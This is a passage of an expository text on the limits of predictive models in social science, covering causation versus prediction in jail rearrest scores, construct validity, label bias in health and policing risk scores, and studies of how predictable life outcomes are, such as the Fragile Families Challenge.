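In one hypothetical world, unstable income causes both moving and rearrest. Half of the 1,000 people have unstable incomes. Of these, 80% move house, and police rearrest 50% of both those who move and those who don't. Of the people with stable incomes, 20% move, and police rearrest 10% of both groups.

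| | Moved | Of these, rearrested | Did not move | Of these, rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable income | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Stable income | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 210 | 500 | 90 |

The jail never recorded income, so its model can learn only from the bottom row. If a programme stopped people from having to move and changed nothing else, police would still rearrest half of one income group and a tenth of the other, a total of 300 people, or 30%.

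In the other world, income plays no part and moving itself leads to arrest, perhaps because court letters go to the old address. Movers and non-movers are otherwise alike. The same programme would lower the movers' risk to 18%, the same as the non-movers', and rearrests would fall from 300 to 180.

The two worlds have the same best predictions, AUC and R², both on the training data and on any holdout sample with the same proportions. P(Y = 1 | X = 0) is 18% in both worlds, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 30% in the world of unstable income and 18% in the world of lost letters. Anyone deciding whether to pay for the programme needs to know which world they are in.

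Causation can also run from the outcome to the feature. Blood pressure drugs predict high blood pressure well because doctors prescribe them for it, yet taking patients off the drugs would raise their blood pressure. Recording features before the outcome rules out the most obvious cases, since an arrest in June cannot cause a move in March. But expecting an outcome can still affect an earlier feature, as when a man moves in March because he knows the police are looking for him.

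Selection can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose a court charges 400 people who have moved and 400 who have not, and half of each group have long criminal records. After release, the risk of rearrest is 40% for people with long records and 10% for people with short ones, whether or not they have moved. The judge releases everyone who has not moved but releases movers only if their records are short. Among the people released, the rearrest rate is then 10% for movers and 25% for the others. A model trained on them would correctly predict a lower risk for movers, and a test on a holdout sample of released people would confirm it, even though moving does not reduce anyone's risk.

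### What feature importance measures

Builders of larger models often publish feature-importance scores, which rank features by how much they contribute to the predictions. One common method shuffles one column, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling the jail's only column would raise the total squared error from 195.6 to about 224.4 and cut the AUC from 0.64 to 0.50. These figures would be the same in both worlds, because the calculation uses only the model and the table.

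A variable's importance score also depends on which other variables the jail records. If the jail began to record income in the world where income causes both moving and arrest, a new model could predict the 50% or 10% chance of arrest from income alone. The importance of moving would then drop to zero, which correctly reflects that moving doesn't cause arrest in that world. But suppose that moving leads to arrest only through missed hearings, and that the jail records missed hearings. Moving would again score zero, even though preventing moves would prevent arrests. Because of Breiman's Rashomon effect, equally accurate models can also rank variables differently, just as equally accurate recidivism models can disagree about individuals.

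The equivalent for photographs is a heatmap of the regions that most affect the prediction. Andrews and colleagues discuss a 2024 study that predicted political leaning from faces, with a weak correlation of 0.22. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, the nostrils, the outer lip and the edge of the jaw. The researchers reported that liberals had smaller lower faces and suggested hormonal, genetic or developmental causes. Andrews and colleagues reply that these regions are also the parts of a picture that change most when someone tips their head forward. The heatmap may correctly show which regions the model uses, but it is compatible with both a difference in facial structure and a difference in head angle.

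Such scores have a proper use. In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, Broadbent and Grote (2022) describe a model from the company DeepMind that forecasts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Its builders wanted to know whether a feature improved the predictions, not what injures kidneys. This approach is sensible for an alarm, because a doctor then examines the patient. Broadbent and Grote defend it against epidemiologists who would use machine learning only to help with the calculations in causal inference. They think freer use could uncover new concepts in public health, and they advise caution rather than a ban, even for predicting the results of public health measures. The jail's table is a reason for caution, because no method could work out the programme's effect from that table alone.

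### Success in new settings

If a model that predicts well in one jail also works in other counties and later years, its accuracy is probably not a fluke. A correlation that stable does need some causal explanation, but the explanation can be a common cause of the predictor and the outcome, even if neither affects the other.

In the same world of unstable income, a second county might have 30% of people with unstable incomes instead of half. Police there would rearrest about 35% of movers and 14% of everyone else. The AUC would be 0.65, slightly higher than in the county where the jail fitted the model, but moving would still not cause any rearrests. Likewise, a barometer can predict storms in every port without causing them. Andrews and colleagues make a similar argument about models that make predictions from faces. They accept that the models found robust patterns that carried over to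 held-back cases, but object that such patterns can come from the world or from the way people measured it, and that several causal hypotheses always fit.

A more technical version of the reply holds that only causal models can work across settings, which would make success in a new setting good evidence of a cause. *Causal Regularization* (2019) describes this view as increasingly common, but some experiments suggest otherwise. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model for hospital patients that uses only features identified as direct causes of the outcome. A version that used the other features as well generalised even better, presumably because they held information that the recorded causes missed. On the benchmark of new settings in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*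 (2024), most of the specialised methods did about as well as ordinary training, although the paper's own causally inspired method did better than ordinary training on almost all the data sets. Causal knowledge may therefore help a model work in new settings, but many models do so without it.

### Getting causes out of data

Causal discovery algorithms try to find causes in data that did not come from an experiment by looking for patterns of dependence among the recorded facts. In the world of unstable income, moving and rearrest are correlated across the whole table, but not among people with the same kind of income. If the table has a column for income, an algorithm could conclude that moving has no direct effect on rearrest.

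Standard versions of these algorithms need strong assumptions. The records have to include every common cause of the facts in the table, and the way people entered the table must not have created correlations. Effects must also never cancel out. If moving made some people miss court letters and took others away from old accomplices, and these opposite effects were equally strong, the algorithm would detect neither.

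Even when the assumptions hold, the direction of causation can remain unclear. The same pattern would appear if moving made people lose their jobs and the lost income then led to arrest, in which case preventing moves would prevent arrests. Dates might show whether the move or the loss of income came first. If the data has no income column, the algorithm has only the correlation between moving and arrest, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

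Invariance methods use data from several settings to identify features whose relation to the outcome stays the same. In the two counties above, the rearrest rate among movers is 42% in one and 35% in the other, while the rates for people with unstable and stable incomes are 50% and 10% in both. Such a method would keep income as a predictor and drop moving. *Domain Generalization* (2022), which reviews these methods, notes that researchers often interpret the stable features as causal.

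That interpretation requires the settings to differ in ways that expose the unstable features without changing the process behind the outcome. Moving would look stable across two counties with the same mix of incomes, and a county with stricter policing could make even income look unstable. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) also points out that researchers assume different kinds of invariance for different algorithms. These methods can support causal conclusions, but only together with assumptions about how the data arose, and high accuracy on held-out data does not test those assumptions.

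### What evidence of a mechanism adds

The ancient physician Galen complained that physiognomists, who read character from the body, recorded which physical features went with which traits but left out the cause. Evidence about a mechanism is useful because it gives researchers more ways to tell rival explanations apart. If moving leads to arrest because court letters go to the wrong address, researchers can check each step in records the model didn't use. If only five of the 210 rearrested movers had missed a hearing, misdirected letters could explain very little of the gap between movers and non-movers. The steps also suggest cheaper remedies, such as a text message, and places where the effect should be absent, such as a county that already sends texts.

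A plausible account of a mechanism is not evidence that the mechanism exists. Andrews and colleagues discuss a study by Wang and Kosinski, whose model predicted sexual orientation from social media profile photographs with 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women. In a draft, Wang and Kosinski claimed "strong support" for the theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. But the photographs of gay and straight people also differed in glasses, make-up, facial hair and above all the angle of the head, and the study did not measure hormones. Andrews and colleagues conclude that only biological evidence about mechanisms could support such a claim. That standard is reasonable for a claim about a particular biological process, but too strict for the simpler claim that one thing affects another, which a randomised experiment can establish without evidence about the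 mechanism.

### From mugshots to a hypothesis about judges

An accurate model can still point researchers towards causes worth testing. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how economists studied the strategic games in which an algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and the leading theory did not. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) took a similar approach to judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial.

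Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict the judges' detention decisions. A version that used only the pixels of the mugshot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. They stress that the mugshot predicts the judge's decision and that they make no claim about how the defendant will behave.

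Age, sex, race, skin colour and traits that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, explained only part of the model's predictions. To find the rest, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a program that altered a mugshot until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell as far as possible. The resulting pairs differed in little besides the features that affected the prediction, whereas two real faces differ in many irrelevant ways. Researchers who interpret their own pictures may see what they expect, so Ludwig and Mullainathan showed the pairs to independent participants. With practice, these participants picked the face with the higher predicted risk nearly 70% of the time, and many of them said that one face looked better groomed. When the pairs no longer differed in grooming, participants named a second feature, a wider and rounder face, which Ludwig and Mullainathan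 call "heavy-faced".

Judges had released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness of face. Both hypotheses held up on held-out data, but *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) rightly adds that a generated hypothesis "is only the beginning". A well-groomed defendant might also have had a better lawyer or a calmer manner in court.

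Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore ran a separate experiment in which participants acted as judges. Each participant saw criminal charges and prior arrests alongside mugshots that a program had randomly altered to look more or less groomed or heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the alterations were random, this is evidence that these features affected the participants' decisions. But the decisions were hypothetical and the participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether the same features influence real judges in court.

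## What it means for a score to be valid

Ludwig and Mullainathan accurately described their model as a forecast of judges' decisions. Many risk scores have less accurate names. A score for "risk of reoffending", for example, usually comes from a model trained on arrests. Psychologists have worked on the same problem since the 1950s, because they need evidence that a questionnaire called an anxiety test measures anxiety.

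### Two kinds of validity

The standard terms come from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores agree with an outcome recorded later, called the criterion. An employer who asks applicants to arrange blocks doesn't care whether they are good with blocks, as long as the scores predict something useful about their work. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence.

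In their invented example, students take a test called X and later hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Their scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms then sweat. That figure and a description of the experiment are enough to report how well X predicts sweating. Suppose a psychologist adds that X measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students could also sweat at the news. X would then predict sweating just as well, but it would not be a valid measure of anxiety.

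Deciding between the two readings requires other kinds of evidence. Ambition and anxiety should lead to different results if the threat is to the students' money rather than their marks. Scores on X would also support the anxiety reading if they correlated with friends' ratings of how tense each student is, but hardly at all with career aims.

The psychologist Anne Anastasi thought it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. Cronbach and Meehl replied that an inference from a whole pattern of correlations is more than speculation. They added that counsellors often have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test, and then need to know what it measures. Anastasi's rule still works as a defence of a purely predictive tool. A jail that uses a score only to forecast next year's arrests, under conditions much like those in which the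 score was tested, doesn't need a construct (an underlying trait that the score is supposed to measure) unless its staff start to read the score as a measure of how dangerous someone is.

The criterion can also be less accurate than the score it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. If a test disagrees with that rating, the test may be right. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, but they now trust thermometers over touch. So when a risk score and an arrest record disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is closer to what the person did.

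Samuel Messick later made construct validity the overarching concept, as Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. In his account, construct validity includes a test's content, its agreement with criteria and the consequences of using it. Michael Kane treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same number can be valid as a forecast of arrests and invalid as a measure of dangerousness. His method is to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

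### Five steps from a test result to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's method to machine learning. They separate five inferences that people draw from a model's measured performance and give conditions under which each would be sound. The middle column below applies them to a model that predicts rearrest.

| Inference | What it would mean for the model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will do about as well on new people from the same source | The holdout cases are independent of the model, come independently from one population, and are numerous enough |
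| Extrapolation | It will do about as well in other counties, or with reconviction as the outcome | Performance is similar across related outcomes and populations, and results on one accuracy measure are informative about the others |
| Conceptualisation | It is that good at predicting reoffending, the task its users have in mind | The prediction problem captures the task, the data represent the relevant kinds of case, and the accuracy measure reflects success at the task |
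| Predictability | No model could predict reoffending better | The models tried are diverse, the data are plentiful, and the relevant features are in them |
| Decision | A court should detain people who score above some cut-off | The rule reflects the costs and benefits of the action, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

A holdout test supports only generalisation. Each of the other inferences needs evidence from outside the test, and that evidence often supports a narrower claim than people hoped to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to compare object-recognition programs. When a team built a new set of pictures using the original method, the programs did 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Claims about which program was better therefore extrapolated well to the new pictures, but claims about how often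 a program was wrong did not.

The fourth inference is that if models predict an outcome poorly, nobody could predict it well. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine this inference using the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to forecast teenagers' lives in which every model did badly. They find the evidence too weak to call such outcomes inherently unpredictable.

A decision depends on the third inference, unless the court cares about arrests for their own sake, but not on the fourth, since a court could reasonably use a score even if a better one were possible. Freiesleben and Zezulka also agree with Kane that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify acting on the score.

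### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Conceptualisation fails if the recorded outcome, which machine learning researchers call a label, differs systematically from the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) call this problem label bias in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

Random errors are much less serious. If clerks lost one arrest record in ten at random, a model would understate everyone's risk by a tenth but still put people in the right order. But some differences between arrests and offences are systematic. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study which found that Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did the same, because the police concentrated on certain places. Another study estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets still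 varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for speeding.

Public records are prone to this because they often register what an institution did. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, give the example of using admission to intensive care to measure the severity of Covid-19 cases. Admission depends on how ill the patient is, but also on whether the hospital has a free bed. A holdout test won't reveal this distortion, since the holdout outcomes come from the same records.

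### Medical spending as a stand-in for illness

Researchers can rarely measure label bias directly, because doing so requires data on both the outcome of interest and its proxy for the same people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had both in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

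The model uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in roughly the top 3%, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, spending and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on spending and then on health.

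Black and white patients with the same score had similar later costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of this spending gap, including transport, work and childcare, and distrust between patients and doctors.

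To see how much this mattered for the programme, they simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, changing only the recorded outcome. The table describes the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable" spending is spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

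| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the models might seem interchangeable if judged only by overall accuracy. Each model does best on its own outcome and reasonably well on the others.

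The count of chronic conditions is also a recorded outcome, and a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. If Black patients had less access to care, more of their illnesses probably went unrecorded, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one. The blood tests show a gap in the same direction as the counts.

Obermeyer and colleagues regard the manufacturer's choice of outcome as reasonable. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used models by how well they predicted costs. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Retraining the model to predict a combination of health and cost, with the same features and training method, then reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

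In the psychologists' terms, the score had good predictive validity for spending and poor construct validity as a measure of need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* disputes the second point, arguing that cost would have passed a conventional check of either kind of validity and that the objection to using it is ethical. That seems right for a check of whether the score predicts spending. But comparing the illnesses of patients with equal scores is a check of construct validity, and the score failed it.

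### How more information can make a score worse

Modellers commonly give a model every feature they have, assuming that each will either improve its predictions or do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this "kitchen sink" approach can fail under label bias, because a feature may improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the real one.

Suppose a jail releases 1,000 people, each with three earlier arrests. Half return to a heavily patrolled area, where 75% of offences lead to an arrest, and half to a lightly patrolled area, where 40% do. Three arrests then suggest about four offences in the first area and seven or eight in the second. Suppose also that the people from the lightly patrolled area are therefore somewhat more likely to reoffend, and that each person who reoffends does so once.

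| | Released | Reoffend | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many patrols | 500 | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| Few patrols | 500 | 250 (50%) | 100 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 250 (25%) |

A model trained on arrests without the area gives everyone a risk of 25%. A model that also uses the area gives people a risk of 30% in one area and 20% in the other. The second model is better at predicting arrests, with an average squared error of 0.1850 instead of 0.1875 and an AUC of 0.57 instead of 0.50. But it is worse at predicting offences. Its average squared error is 0.2950, compared with 0.2875 for the first model, and its AUC is 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.50 expected from chance.

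The general result concerns a recorded outcome Y′, the outcome that matters Y, the features X that the model already uses, and one more feature Z. Let p be the best prediction of Y′ from X alone, and q the best prediction from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the expected squared error for the outcome that matters by

E[(q − Y)²] − E[(p − Y)²] = E[(q − p)²] − 2 × E[Cov(q, Y | X)]

The first term on the right is the average squared distance by which the new feature moves the predictions, so it can't be negative. The covariance in the second term is positive if, among people with the same X, higher predictions go with higher values of the real outcome. Adding Z reduces the error only if the second term is larger than the first. In the example, the area moves each prediction by 0.05, so the first term is 0.0025. The shift is in the wrong direction, so the covariance is −0.0025 and the error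 rises by 0.0025 + 0.0050 = 0.0075.

The paper's rule is therefore to leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it correlates with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the real outcome in the other. A feature that has no correlation with the real outcome should also be left out. The proof for a single feature assumes that the prediction changes linearly with it. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because the formula shows that a feature can do harm even when both correlations have the same sign, if its correlation with the real outcome is weak enough.

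Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the medical-spending problem, using a synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer's team had released. Both of their models predicted future spending, one from all 150 features and the other from only the 128 that described current health, without past spending, age, sex or race. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and also more Black patients.

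A model that forecasts arrests still forecasts arrests, rather than offences, when a feature is left out. In the invented example, the model that leaves out area still estimates everyone's risk at 25%, although 45% of them reoffend. If other people in the table had different numbers of earlier arrests, those numbers would still partly reflect where the police had looked.

### When a stand-in is good enough

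A defender of risk scores can rightly reply that some proxy, or stand-in, for the outcome is unavoidable. Nobody has a complete list of offences, and the outcomes for a model of ten-year heart disease risk take ten years to observe. For many purposes, a proxy only has to put people in the right order. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues make a similar point about predictions used as a proxy for the effect of an intervention. If a programme has a fixed number of places for the people at the top of a list, the proxy is adequate as long as it ranks people in the same order as the effect would.

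For arrests, we can write down when the order survives. Leaving aside arrests of people who did nothing, and still assuming at most one offence each,

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest, given an offence)

If an offence is equally likely to lead to an arrest whoever commits it, ranking people by their risk of arrest also ranks them by their risk of offending. If the person less likely to offend is more likely to be caught, the ranking is right only when the ratio between the two people's risks of offending is larger than the ratio between their chances of being caught. In the example, people in the lightly patrolled area are 1.25 times as likely to reoffend, but an offence in the other area is almost 1.9 times as likely to lead to an arrest, so the ranking is wrong. If only 20% of people in the heavily patrolled area reoffended, people in the lightly patrolled area would be 2.5 times as likely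 to reoffend. The arrest rate in the heavily patrolled area would then be 15%, below the other area's 20%, and the ranking would be right.

Outside records offer one way to check a score's validity. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores reports of child abuse with a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. Officials decide whether to remove a child, so removal could be a poor guide to harm. According to Coston and colleagues, researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to end up in hospital with an injury, and argued that removal was therefore a reasonable proxy. The finding supports that argument because hospital records don't come from the child welfare office. But Coston and colleagues also pass on a warning that a second measure may share the faults of the first. For instance, some families may be less likely to take an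 injured child to hospital. An overall correlation is also not enough to validate a proxy. Medical spending correlates strongly with illness, but Obermeyer's team found the distortion only when they compared groups with the same score.

Recording the real outcome for a small sample can also help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a model may still show which features do harm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for using such a sample to choose between recorded outcomes. Its test on the medical-spending problem compared total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions as possible outcomes, using 1,024 patients (3% of those available), with equal numbers of Black and white patients.

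When nobody can observe the real outcome, as with offending, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions. Using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, they trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and earlier arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They then simulated offending by the same people, varying how strongly the district was linked to it. The model without the district predicted the simulated offences better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and the model with the district did better if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which assumption is true of that county.

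## How well the outcomes of individual lives can be predicted

A school or jail that records exactly the outcome it cares about may still be unable to forecast it. Over the past decade, social scientists have run contests and large studies to find out how predictable individual lives are. They often had far more data about each person than an agency usually does, but most of their forecasts were still poor.

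### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and later the children themselves, visited homes, and gave the children vocabulary and reading tests. In 2017 the study team had age-15 data that no outside researcher had seen, so it was possible to hold a fair contest to predict outcomes at that age. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest.

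Entrants to the Fragile Families Challenge received 12,942 features for each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes from age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. Two of the outcomes were the child's average school grades and "grit", a questionnaire measure of perseverance. The other four were whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training.

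The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka list some of the best out-of-sample R² scores: 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoff. An R² of 0.19 means that the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only 10% smaller than it would have been from predicting the average grade for every child.

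The organisers also tested a regression with four features picked by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This small model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were similar. For each outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes, so averaging the entries improved accuracy only a little. All the teams also predicted poorly for the same few families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

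By then, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles based on the study, and many of them believed they understood these families' lives fairly well. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile that belief with the results. The understanding may be poor. Prediction may be the wrong test of it, since a researcher can describe the wealth gap between Black and white Americans without being able to predict anyone's wealth. Or existing theories may be correct but incomplete, because they do not explain why such outcomes are hard to predict.

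### Interviews with forty of the families

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts of school grades had failed. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The lead interviewer in each case knew neither the prediction nor the grades.

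They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first part, irreducible error, is the noise term from the earlier formula for bias and variance, averaged over everyone. The second part, learning error, combines squared bias and variance.

The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error. One was events that happened after the last features were recorded. A girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Bella had a settled childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Other events were smaller. Charles attended an online school, and the survey happened to cover the one term when he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15. His grades recovered after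 his mother banned him from the basement.

Another source of error was facts that interviewers could have recorded earlier but did not. Lola got to school every morning during a difficult period because an elderly neighbour got her ready. The model predicted an average of 3.04, but hers was 3.75. The third source was coarse measurement. At age nine, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. She later described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from children whose relationships with their mothers were merely distant, and it predicted 2.71, but her average was 1.25.

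These are explanations after the event, the kind that Hofman, Sharma and Watts distrust. Some children who lose a father keep up their grades, and 40 families are too few to show how often such a loss lowers them. The lead interviewer did not know the grades, which makes a tidy story less likely, but the families knew how things had turned out. The interviews are better evidence on whether a few missing questions would have greatly improved the forecasts. They did not uncover a short list of such questions, and what had mattered differed from one family to the next.

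Learning error was probably large too. Even if each of the 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 training families.

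### Hundreds of outcomes and very little skill

The Challenge's six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. These included honours courses, drug selling, family income and whether the home was dark inside. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and measured the best one's accuracy on separate data. For the outcomes that had also been in the Challenge, their models were about as accurate as those of the winning teams.

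The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen procedure did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, a term from weather forecasting, where a complex model has to outperform a simple rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". They defined skill as the R² of the winning procedure minus the R² of a simple benchmark, a regression on the one feature most strongly correlated with the outcome, which the computer picked automatically. Median skill was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, it was only 0.06.

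Height appeared to be an exception, with a skill of about 0.3. The benchmark had used only the child's sex, so Cantrell and colleagues manually added one feature, the child's height percentile at age nine.

| Model | R² for measured height | R² for self-reported height |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only (the benchmark) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Sex and height percentile at nine | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Winning procedure | 0.62 | 0.61 |

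The apparent skill came almost entirely from comparison with a weak benchmark. Anyone who reports that a complex model beats a simple one should therefore say how carefully the simple one was designed.

This test was harder in some ways than the task an agency faces. The forecasts looked six years ahead, whereas social services often want to know about the next few weeks or months. An agency may also have records on many more people and can tailor its model to one outcome. In other ways the test was easier. Agencies rarely have such detailed histories. Their models must also work on later years, when old patterns may no longer hold, whereas Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age at the same time.

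A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. In the jail example, R² was 0.07, yet one group was rearrested at more than twice the rate of the other. An agency with 50 places on a voluntary programme might reasonably prefer a weak ranking to none. Caseworkers who make their own forecasts, like models, cannot foresee a father's death. The results give less reason to abandon forecasting than to avoid paying for a complicated model that no one has compared with a simple one.

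### Births in the Netherlands

A survey of a few thousand families may be too small to predict individual outcomes well. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest that removed this limit. Entrants used information from 2020 and earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023.

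The data came from two sources. A long-running survey on subjects such as health, values, relationships and whether people wanted children supplied 987 training cases with known outcomes and 395 holdout cases. The official registers of the whole population supplied training data on about four million people, with decades of records on work, income, education, housing and family ties. The researchers who took part numbered 147. Sivak and colleagues scored the forecasts with F1, which combines the share of flagged people who had a child with the share of new parents who were flagged.

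| Forecast | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, existing children, partner and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have children | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model (boosted decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Transformer trained on sequences of life events | not tried | 0.57 |
| Language model fine-tuned on life histories | not tried | 0.57 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

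The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. The best survey model identified a similar share of new parents, about two-thirds, but 91% of the people it flagged had a child.

The first row makes the best models look better than they were. F1 is calculated from yes-or-no forecasts. The demographic baseline predicted a child only for people whose estimated chance of having one was above one half, while several teams adjusted their cut-off to raise the score. About 15% of the people in the registers had a child, so forecasting a child for everyone would give an F1 of 2 × 0.15 / 1.15, or 0.26, which is higher than the baseline's 0.19. The comparison with stated intentions is more informative. A single survey question about whether and when people wanted a child gave an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models did better.

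The two columns are also not directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey had a child, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted both the training and the holdout data to the register's lower rate, the survey model's F1 score fell to 0.63. The register model had four million cases but no question about intentions, and its squared error on the same holdout people was still larger than the survey model's.

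More cases would not have helped much. When Sivak and colleagues cut the register training data to the size of the survey, the F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.50, but almost all of the gain from extra data came within the first 100,000 people. The survey model improved little after about 1,000 people. Combining the top models did not improve the predictions, and all five of the best register models missed the same 21% of new parents.

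The last row comes from a simulation of how accurately births could be predicted if chance in reproduction were the only source of error. Sivak and colleagues created an artificial population whose ages, partners and intentions came from real survey answers. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying immediately. A random draw based on medical research determined the month in which each of them conceived, if at all, and another determined whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. People without a partner had no children, and those who did not want a child had one only if contraception failed. A simple model then predicted the simulated births from age, partner and intention. Since only chance otherwise affected the outcome, the model's remaining errors were due to chance.

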